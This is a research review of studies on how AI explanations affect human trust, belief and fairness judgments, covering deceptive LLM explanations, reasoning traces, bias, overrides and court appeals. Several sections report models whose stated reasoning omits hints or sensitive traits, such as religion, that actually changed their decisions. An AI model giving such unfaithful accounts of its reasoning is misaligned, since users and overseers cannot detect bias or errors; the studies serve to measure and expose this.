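Language models' explanations often give reasons why an answer is right instead of describing how the model arrived at it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such reasons add to the effect of a false label. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false". Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Both groups got a mixture of correct and incorrect feedback.

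A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason to the label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, making both effects a little over 40% larger. Danry and colleagues had selected the explanations that best fitted each headline, so these figures are for fairly polished deception.

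They also report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Part of this difference may reflect how far people could move their ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point but down by three.

People who scored well on a test of careful thinking, which measures whether they resist the first answer that comes to mind, were not significantly less likely to be misled. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when a false reason came with it. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain this, though they measured only how much people thought they knew.

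Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who can change an AI system's explanations but not its answers. They gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. The AI's answer was wrong for 30 of the questions, and a language model wrote a supporting explanation for every answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. In about 65% of cases they named the explanation, and in those cases trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

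That near-equality holds only where people said they had relied on the explanation. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. The gap was much wider where people relied on their own knowledge (5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones) and on easy questions (4.98 and 3.69). On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

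Every answer in Fan and colleagues' study came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much people would have trusted the same answers without one. This weakens their conclusion that persuasive explanations keep trust high when the answer is wrong. Someone who has no idea about a hard chemistry question might rate every answer near the middle of the scale, and a rating of 4.5 is not far above the middle. The result does show that the explanations gave people who relied on them almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

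### Five ways to present the same kind of answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group that saw no explanation. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes.

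One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. "False trust" in the last column is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
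| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right answers by almost 14. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw it judged more accurately than those who saw only the answer (60.4% against 53.8%). By the study's own measure of false trust, the group without explanations did worst. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to the groups at random, so the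 other groups should have known just as little.

Showing readers arguments both for and against an answer worked best, reducing acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven answers. The approach is still promising because readers can see from the counter-arguments where a mistake might be.

The study gives better evidence that readers judge an explanation by how well it reads. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they contained no record of how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answers. Participants felt that they understood something they could not have learned from the text. Lazar's definition of explanation excludes such cases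 because it requires the understanding to be *justified*.

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, those figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. More than half of the answers that came with an unhelpful trace were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. A company that replaces traces with smoother text may remove that warning without meaning to deceive anyone.

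### Stated reasons that leave out what changed the answer

A model's stated reasons can also be an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right. LIME and SHAP probe a model from outside, but a language model can give a decision and its reasons in the same text, so readers can easily assume that the reasons describe what happened inside the model.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in the question. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the explanation includes it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing details could influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found the same problem in newer models built to reason at length. For some types of hint, the written reasoning included the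 hint in as few as 25% of the cases where it changed the answer.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models hints that pointed to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and compared their reasoning text with the answers that users see. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option, the hint appeared in both texts 32.4% of the time, only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. A person who read only the answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

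Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, including ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern" that a long reasoning text might contain by accident, so the 55.4% may be too high. Users of the leading commercial models usually can't read the full reasoning because, as Palod and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them something closer to a summary.

Even the full reasoning is a less reliable record of what influenced a model's answer when the influence comes from outside the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, found that all 15 models they tested were less likely to state in their reasoning that they had decided to suit the user's preferences when those preferences came from material retrieved by a software tool, such as emails.

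The same omission occurs without planted hints, in decisions much like the lender's. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, then looked at the pairs that received different decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. When it rejected the application, it wrote that the applicant's debt was too high for their income. When it approved the other version, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. It didn't mention religion in either response.

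Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed listed religion as a factor. In the hiring task, several models favoured women or people with names associated with Black Americans by about three to five points, and their explanations usually didn't list gender or race as a factor. If a lender copied such a model's explanation into a refusal letter, the letter could give "debt too high for income" as the principal reason, and the applicant would have no cause to suspect any other.

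A language model can respond differently to the same application on two occasions, so no single pair proves that religion changed the decision. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of pairs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should not treat one run of a model as conclusive in any faithfulness test. The comparison by Arcuschin and colleagues largely meets this objection with respect to the bias, but the 12.4% probably includes some decisions that religion did not affect, so leaving it out of those explanations was correct.

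Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend models' explanations of themselves. They argue that tests based on tricking a model become uninformative as models improve and the tricks stop working. Their own test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient, and an observer must guess its prediction for a younger but otherwise identical patient. If age decided the first case, a faithful explanation should mention it, and the observer should then guess better.

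The observers were five other language models, which made each guess once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues calculate the gain as (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀), where *A*₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

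But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Misleading explanations did not usually involve a sensitive trait, however. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues infer that most failures occur because complicated judgments are hard to put into words.

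This is compatible with the hidden preferences in the loan experiment. An explanation that cites income, debt and credit history can predict most of a model's decisions and still omit a religious preference that changes the outcome in a few cases out of a hundred. That explanation might satisfy a bank that wants to know how its model generally behaves, but the omitted preference may have decided the outcome for an applicant whose case was close.

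### When explanations help people catch errors

In some experiments explanations do improve people's decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed two earlier studies to learn why explanations helped in one and not in the other. They start from an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in a case perfectly. An explanation cannot help this person, because a program computed it from the case and the prediction, which the person already has. Explanations can therefore help only people who overlook something, and the more people overlook, the more an explanation could help.

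To measure this, Guo and colleagues compare the ideal decision-maker's expected score, *R*₁, with *R*₀, the best score anyone could get by always giving the same answer without looking at the case. The difference, *R*₁ − *R*₀, is the value of the information in the case. They then estimate how much of this value people's unaided judgments already capture. The rest is the most an explanation could add.

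In one of the studies, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. Their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the available value. Explanations raised accuracy by 10 percentage points when LIME highlighted the words that influenced the model, and by 8 points when people saw similar reviews for comparison. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations could add almost nothing to what people could already see, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

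However, highlighting words at random raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by 7 points. Random highlights don't show what the model relied on, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, perhaps closer reading. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that people caught a system's mistakes, since they can become more accurate just by following a system more often if it is usually right. Palod and colleagues note that in the product-review study, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right.

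Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help only if they let people verify the recommendation. In practice, checking the explanation has to be easier than redoing the task. An applicant can check the lender's rule by redoing the sum in seconds. Checking a page of physics is often no easier than solving the problem, because a reader who can check every step could probably have solved it themselves.

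Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that explanations must be verifiable to be useful. An explanation can draw attention to a neglected detail, and even a general statement of how often a model is wrong can prompt people to use their own knowledge. The results with random highlights support their view, at least for overall accuracy.

The evidence on catching wrong answers, though, fits Fok and Weld's condition quite well. Danry and colleagues found that false reasons did less to make people believe false headlines when they were illogical, meaning that the conclusion would not follow even if the reason were true. Belief was 0.35 points lower than with logical reasons, about as much as a false reason had added. A reader can notice a gap in logic without knowing the facts, although illogical reasons against true headlines were not significantly less effective than logical ones. According to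 Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers can look up a source and see an inconsistency for themselves.

Readers can't check in the same way whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The law students could have studied their rules for hours without learning that the model used race. Lakkaraju and Bastani therefore let the six students who had not taken part in the main test explore the model with an interactive tool that could show, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but with the tool, the students no longer depended on someone else to decide whether race came up. A loan applicant could do the same only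 if the lender allowed questions about its model.

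## How people judge a model's fairness once it is explained

The law students who judged the bail model mostly looked for race and gender in the explanation, and they tended to trust the model if they found neither. Other researchers have measured perceived fairness by asking people directly how fair a model seems after they read an explanation of it. Measured fairness is fairness of outcome, which an auditor can calculate from the decisions and the true outcomes. Explanations can help people catch unfair models only if people see a model as less fair when its measured fairness is low, and then act on that judgment.

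### Four explanations of one prediction

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American online workers to judge a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The model used five items from the Broward County records: race, age, earlier convictions, juvenile convictions and the seriousness of the charge. It was right about two-thirds of the time. For each of six defendants, participants read the facts, made their own prediction, and then saw the model's prediction with an explanation. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

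Each participant saw only one of four styles of explanation. An influence-based explanation listed the items, each with a row of plus or minus signs showing how strongly it counted in the model. A demographic explanation gave percentages from the training data, such as the share of people with more than ten earlier convictions who had reoffended. Both are global explanations, which describe the model or its data in general and hardly change from one defendant to the next.

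The other two styles are local, meaning they explain a single prediction. A sensitivity-based explanation listed changes that would have reversed the prediction, which makes it a counterfactual explanation. A case-based explanation gave the number of people in the training data with details identical to the defendant's, and the share of them who had done what the model predicted.

One fairness problem affected the whole model. Half the participants judged a model that was trained on the original records and in which being African-American raised the predicted risk of reoffending. The other half judged a model trained on records that the researchers had altered to reduce this bias. The alteration changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Because the model is a logistic regression, a weight of 0.177 multiplies the predicted odds of reoffending by *e*^0.177, or about 1.19, which raises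 a risk of 50% to 54%.

A weight this small can reverse the prediction only for people whose risk is already close to 50%, so the original model treated similar cases unequally. It would have made the opposite prediction for 23 defendants if they had been of the other race, while race made no difference for 992 others. Each participant saw six defendants, two of whom were among the 23.

Participants noticed both problems, rating the altered model fairer than the original and giving lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Dodge and colleagues do not identify any style as best at revealing the model-wide bias. The local styles were better at exposing unequal treatment of similar cases, especially the sensitivity-based one, which showed readers directly that a different race would have reversed the prediction. Readers of an influence-based explanation had to work out that this defendant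 was close enough to the dividing line for a small weight to matter.

Participants' prior attitudes also mattered. About a third thought it was fair to use race in predicting crime, or were neutral about it, and this group did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. The researchers had expected the sensitivity-based style to stand out most when it explained race-dependent predictions from the original model. Their first analysis did not show this (*p* = 0.66). The pattern appeared only after they took participants' views on race into account (*p* = 0.03). Because they had tried several combinations of attitudes before choosing that analysis, the result needs to be replicated.

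People who already trusted machine learning rated the model as even fairer when they saw a global explanation. Dodge and colleagues recommend global explanations for evaluating a model and local ones for examining individual cases. Their advice on local explanations has better support, since the global explanations in this experiment seem to have reassured people who were already inclined to approve.

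Case-based explanations showed most plainly how uncertain the model's predictions were, and they were also the least popular style, with slightly lower ratings than the global styles. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The model adds up weights and never compares defendants, but the participant had noticed a real weakness in its predictions. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had done what the model predicted the defendant would do.

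Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one changed how fair they thought the model was.

### One explanation or several

Dodge and colleagues took their four styles of explanation from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), in which Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues tested them on invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Every decision went against the person it affected. In one, an insurer refuses its cheapest rate to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. The case-based explanation tells her about Claire, a 38-year-old customer with similar habits who had an accident the following year.

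Binns and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, they interviewed 19 people in a laboratory, who reacted strongly to the details of the explanations. Some objected to any judgment based on other people's behaviour, and a remark by one of them became the paper's title. Others liked sensitivity-based explanations because they gave the applicant something to act on. In the second study, 325 people online each rated 12 cases and saw either one explanation style throughout or no explanation. In the third, 65 people saw the same person refused by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained the refusal in a different style.

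Explanation style made little difference to people who saw only one style. There were exceptions, such as how fair the process seemed in the loan cases, but they formed no general pattern. When people saw all four styles, style affected how fair the process seemed and how appropriate the factors seemed, for both loans and insurance. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently against sensitivity-based ones.

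Researchers call an experiment between-subjects if each group sees one version, and within-subjects if the same people see every version. The two designs can disagree for statistical reasons alone, because some people rate everything higher than others do, which adds noise to a between-subjects comparison. Suppose this general generosity has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the remaining variation in ratings has a standard deviation of 0.6. With 65 people per style, the difference between two styles has a standard error of √(2 × (0.8² + 0.6²) / 65), or about 0.18 points, in a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design each person's generosity cancels out, which leaves √(2 × 0.6² / 65), or about 0.11. A true difference of 0.3 points is therefore 1.7 standard errors in the between-subjects design, which usually falls short of significance, and nearly three in the within-subjects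 design, which is easy to detect.

This probably isn't what happened here, because the tests that Binns and colleagues report appear to treat every rating as if it came from a different person, which gives up the advantage. More likely, the comparison itself changed the ratings. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see the same style get used to it and attend to the details of the case, whereas seeing several explanations of one decision makes the differences between styles stand out. They add that all the styles contained the same inputs, so anyone with firm views about those inputs would give similar ratings whichever style they saw.

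People also have no obvious standard for rating an explanation on its own. Sarah might read about Claire and think mainly about the price. If another insurer then tells her how much she would have to cut her night driving to get the cheap rate, she is likely to notice that she learned nothing from Claire's story that she could act on.

Dodge and colleagues' results fit this account. In their final analysis, the strongest effect was the difference between predictions that depended on race and those that did not, which each participant could compare directly. No participant could compare the original model with the altered one, or one explanation style with another. The difference between the models had a much weaker effect, and the overall difference between styles was only marginally significant.

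Which study design is more informative depends on who will read the explanation. Most refused applicants receive a single letter, although Binns and colleagues note that someone shopping around for credit might see several. A regulator or design team comparing four draft letters is like the 65 people who saw every style, and will probably overestimate how much the choice of style matters to applicants.

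Participants who thought the process was fair also tended to think the person deserved the outcome. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.48 in an earlier analysis of 45 studies of human decisions. The direction of influence is unclear, because people answered both questions about the same case within moments of each other. If judgments of the process influence judgments of the outcome, a lender could make its refusals seem deserved by making its procedure look fair.

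### Outcomes, inputs and the reader's own picture

The participants in these studies judged decisions about strangers or invented people. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) instead gave people a decision about themselves. They told 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that a new algorithm would decide who qualified for "Masters" status, which gives access to better-paid work. Each worker then learned whether they had passed or failed. The researchers had actually assigned the results at random, which they revealed at the end.

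Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Wang and colleagues also showed everyone a table of error rates. Half the workers saw rates that were nearly equal across groups, and half saw very unequal rates, such as errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women. The unequal table lowered ratings by only about 0.4 points, so failing had more than twice the effect of seeing clear evidence of bias against whole groups. Failing hardly changed the ratings of workers with more than a bachelor's degree, however.

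Wang and colleagues told some workers that the organisation published the algorithm's features, how it was optimised and how accurate it was, and told others that it published nothing. This made no overall difference to perceived fairness. But the unequal error rates lowered perceived fairness by about half a point more when the organisation claimed to be open. Wang and colleagues suggest that openness may raise people's expectations. The result is limited evidence about explanations, because workers were told that the information existed but never saw it.

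Applicants' opinions of a lender are harder to use as evidence of its fairness because the outcome affects those opinions. Everyone who receives a refusal letter has a reason to be disappointed, so their complaints may be weak evidence of bias. A biased lender that approves most applicants could still receive good ratings from most of them.

A model's inputs also draw some of the reader's attention away from the explanation. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations and found that people tended to accept inputs that were reliable and relevant to the decision but objected to unrelated ones. Conservatives minded the use of race and gender less than liberals did. At least 23 of the studies took place in the United States, so these attitudes may not hold elsewhere.

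The reviewers found mixed evidence on whether explanations make a system seem fairer. In one study, explanations made a news recommender seem fairer. In another, by Lee, Jain and colleagues, explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a division was unequal, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. One study found that transparency increased perceived fairness, while Wang and colleagues found no effect. A good explanation should make a fair system look fairer and an unfair one look less fair, so studies of different systems should get different results.

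How people interpret an explanation may depend on how they already imagine the system works. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that people judge fairness mainly against their mental model, meaning their idea of what the system contains and how it reaches decisions. Someone with little time or motivation may form that idea from superficial cues. A system could then pass a formal test of fairness and still seem unjust to that person, because their idea of it is wrong. The project is at an early theoretical stage and has no data yet.

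*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that beliefs about causes matter. In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers surveyed 85 people, recruited largely through computing and data-science groups. The survey described a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems: one that is 88% accurate for both races, one that is 83% accurate for both, and one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

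When participants had no figures for the separate models, or the figures were equal, they preferred equal accuracy. When they saw a difference, they often judged it fairer to keep it, even though a system that is 88% accurate for both races would leave nobody worse off. They seem to have taken the difference as a sign that cancer is harder to detect in one group, and to have thought a fair system would reflect that. It is less clear how the amount of training data affected their judgments. Tong and colleagues write in their abstract that people accepted differences more readily when these matched an imbalance in the data, but in their introduction they write that people were less accepting when they attributed the difference to biased or imbalanced data collection.

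Even specialists cannot settle such cases by calculation, because formal measures of fairness often conflict. Starke and colleagues also report a study in which people who understood a mathematical definition of fairness were more likely to reject it. Perceived and measured fairness therefore sometimes differ because people understand the measure and disagree with it, not because they are mistaken.

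### Overriding a model that looks unfair

Few of the studies in the 2021 review looked at what people do once a system seems unfair to them. A human decision-maker can override the system, and *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested whether overrides make decisions fairer. In the study, 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Recruitment software makes similar guesses when it selects who sees a job advertisement, and a professor mistaken for a teacher may never see an advertisement for a suitable job.

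Each of the 14 biographies came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong by design. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors, so all its errors followed the gender stereotype.

One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw an explanation that highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". A third saw one that highlighted words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers produced the highlights by applying LIME to two real models, each restricted to a different vocabulary. They chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so all three groups saw the same recommendations and only the explanations differed.

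| Words highlighted | Perceived fairness (1–5) | Accuracy of final decisions | Gender gap in mistaking professors for teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 59.5% | 19.3 points |
| Related to the job | 3.53 | 56.9% | Wider than 19.3 points |
| Related to gender | 2.54 | 58.0% | 9.7 points |

People who saw gender-related words rated the AI one point less fair than people who saw job-related words. They also overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the study. Across both groups, participants who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overrode 31%. This last difference is only a correlation. Participants answered the fairness questions after the task, so some may have rated the AI unfair because they had just disagreed with it so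 often.

Despite the extra overrides, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the three groups. Neither kind of highlighting helped people tell wrong recommendations from right ones. As people's opinion of the AI fell, they corrected more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, at about the same rate. People became more or less willing to follow the AI, but their reliance on it did not become more appropriate.

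The decisions did become fairer by one measure. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of men professors. Gender-related highlights halved this gap because people made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men. Suppose people judge 100 women and 100 men, all professors, and mistake 41 of the women and 22 of the men for teachers. If they instead mistake 37 women and 27 men, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 10, but total mistakes rise from 63 to 64.

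This narrowing of the gap depended on how the researchers had chosen the biographies, although someone who cares about how errors fall on different groups could reasonably call it progress. All the AI's errors followed the stereotype, so anyone who reacted to gender-related words by calling more women professors and more men teachers was bound to narrow the gap, whether or not they could spot a mistake. If the AI had erred in the opposite direction, the same reaction would have widened the gap.

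Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. They raised the AI's fairness ratings by a point, and the gap between women and men grew because people became more willing to accept stereotyped recommendations. Two of the three fairness questions concerned the AI's procedures, and the third asked whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. Participants could reasonably rate a procedure that relies on "phd" as fairer than one that relies on "wife", but those ratings do not show that the results are fair.

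### A model that leaves out gender

Schoeffer and colleagues use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a system is fair if it ignores sensitive information. This idea fails when other inputs carry the same information. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice this. They took real records from Prosper, an American lending website, and gave each borrower an invented gender, arranged so that women repaid on time less often than men. One model used gender directly. Another used the borrower's college instead, and some of the colleges admitted only women.

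The researchers had 350 people judge applicants in sets of ten, with the help of one of these models. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. So its approval rate for women was two-thirds of its rate for men, below the four-fifths that American discrimination law uses as a warning sign. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

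People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included a women's college. Some took the chart as information about the college, and one wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". People who saw no chart relied on their own opinions of the schools.

In both cases the chart made people's decisions less fair. Participants who saw a chart approved fewer women than those who saw only the predictions, while their approval of men barely changed. This happened even when they had recognised the bias. Their decisions also became more accurate, which is unsurprising because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often.

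This seems to contradict Schoeffer and colleagues' finding that participants resisted the stereotype when they saw gender-related words. The difference may come from how the explanations were designed. In the biographies, gender-related words were the only highlighted evidence, so a reader who rejected them had no other stated reason to follow the AI. In the loan charts, gender was one bar among several, so a reader could ignore it and still find enough bars against the applicant to agree with the model. Some of Goyal and colleagues' participants reasoned this way.

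After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which colleges mostly women attended. This information led participants who had the college model and a chart to rate the model less fair and approve more women, though accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Without a chart, it changed participants' opinion of the model but not the balance between men and women in their decisions.

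Still, people who had both the chart and the warnings did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The warnings seem mostly to have undone the damage the chart caused. A bank that gives its loan officers charts without warnings might get less fair decisions than if it showed them only the scores. Someone must also have measured the bias before the bank can warn about it, and a bank that knows about the bias could try to correct the model instead.

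### A fairer model that looks worse

The opposite mistake is to reject a model because its explanation mentions a sensitive feature. Suppose the lender with the points rule discovers that women with one year in their job repay as reliably as men with four, because many of these women have just returned from caring for children. The rule does not use gender, but it leads the lender to refuse many women who would have repaid. A woman who earns 35 thousand and has been in her job for a year scores 70 + 3 = 73, below the required 80.

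The lender could correct this by giving women with short tenure 9 extra points. She would then score 82 and get the loan, and the lender would wrongly refuse fewer women. But an explanation of the new rule would have to include gender, so a reader who checks for sensitive features would approve of the old rule and object to the new one. The new rule might also be illegal. Goyal and colleagues had to invent the gender data for their experiment because American lenders are not allowed to consider gender in loan decisions.

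Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which using sensitive information left women or Black people better off. Dodge and colleagues also kept race as an input in the model they corrected for racial bias.

Starke and colleagues describe experiments by Nyarko and colleagues in which participants generally disliked the use of race and gender in decisions about pretrial release. Support rose substantially once participants learned that including these features could lead to better outcomes for minorities. Information about results changed their minds, and an applicant cannot get that information from a list of the inputs that counted in one decision.

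## An explained court ruling and the willingness to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin used a court case to test whether an explanation makes people less willing to challenge a decision that went against them. Courts in several countries already use AI. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* mentions its use in sentencing in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia, and a German court that uses it to prepare template text for judgments on air passengers' claims.

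ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release of 10 November, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, a second got a process explanation of how the AI worked, and a third got an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation. Both explanations raised trust. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and affective trust (emotional confidence in it) from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. All three figures are above the midpoint of 4, so the average participant still leaned towards appealing.

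The process explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the outcome explanation (0.93). A general description of how the AI works can't show people that the ruling in their own case was right. It can improve their opinion of the system, which gives them some reason to expect fewer mistakes, but that reason is weak for someone who knows the facts of their own dispute.

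The researchers conclude that explanations build trust by making the process feel fair, mainly because people feel respected. Respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations "signal that the court respects people's need to understand" the process and the decision.

Percentages of this kind usually come from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through some intermediate factor and the rest. Suppose an explanation raises ratings of respect by 1.2 points, and each extra point of respect goes with 0.8 more points of trust. The route through respect accounts for 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 points, or 69% of a total rise in trust of 1.4 points. Random assignment shows only that the explanation caused the 1.2-point rise in respect. The 0.8 figure is a correlation, and it may partly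 arise because people who trust a court are more likely to feel that it respected them. The reported percentages also concern trust, so they don't show how much of the fall in intended appeals came from feeling respected.

### Acceptance or discouragement

The result may be good for both courts and litigants. Appeals cost money and take up judges' time, and a loser who understands why a sound ruling went against them can stop spending. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a paper on the right to an explanation in court, distinguishes between the instrumental value of contesting a ruling, which is the correction of errors, and the intrinsic value, which is respect for litigants' dignity. An explanation might provide some of that respect without an appeal.

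But an explanation could also discourage people from appealing against wrong rulings, so fewer errors would come to light. AI-assisted courts may well produce such rulings. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be "Talked Into" Verdicts* (2026) describes experiments based on real appellate decisions. The results indicated that AI systems may be highly persuadable in legal settings. One of the researchers, Suttle, warned against outcomes that depend more on the advocate's skill than on the law and the facts. A litigant with the weaker lawyer could lose a case they should have won, and a clear explanation of how the system reached its recommendation could then discourage them from appealing.

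A made-up example shows why average willingness to appeal cannot settle the matter. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 100 of the rulings are wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. Without explanations, 60% of the losers appeal, whether the ruling is sound or wrong. Explanations then reduce the total from 600 appeals to 450, which could happen in either of two ways:

| | Appeals against 900 sound rulings | Appeals against 100 wrong rulings | Wrong rulings left standing |
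|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 540 | 60 | 40 |
| Explanations discourage everyone equally | 405 | 45 | 55 |
| Explanations help people spot wrong rulings | 369 | 81 | 19 |

The Dublin study measured the average intention to appeal. The press release mentions three groups that differed in the explanation they received, but it doesn't mention any variation in whether the ruling was correct. Such a design can show that explanations lower the intention to appeal, but it can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because both would produce that result.

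The participants also faced no legal bill or deadline and had no lawyer to advise them, so their answers may be a poor guide to what real litigants would do. None of the three groups received a ruling made without AI. People who learn only that AI helped to decide against them may distrust the ruling for that reason. If so, the explanations partly repaired distrust that the mention of AI had created.

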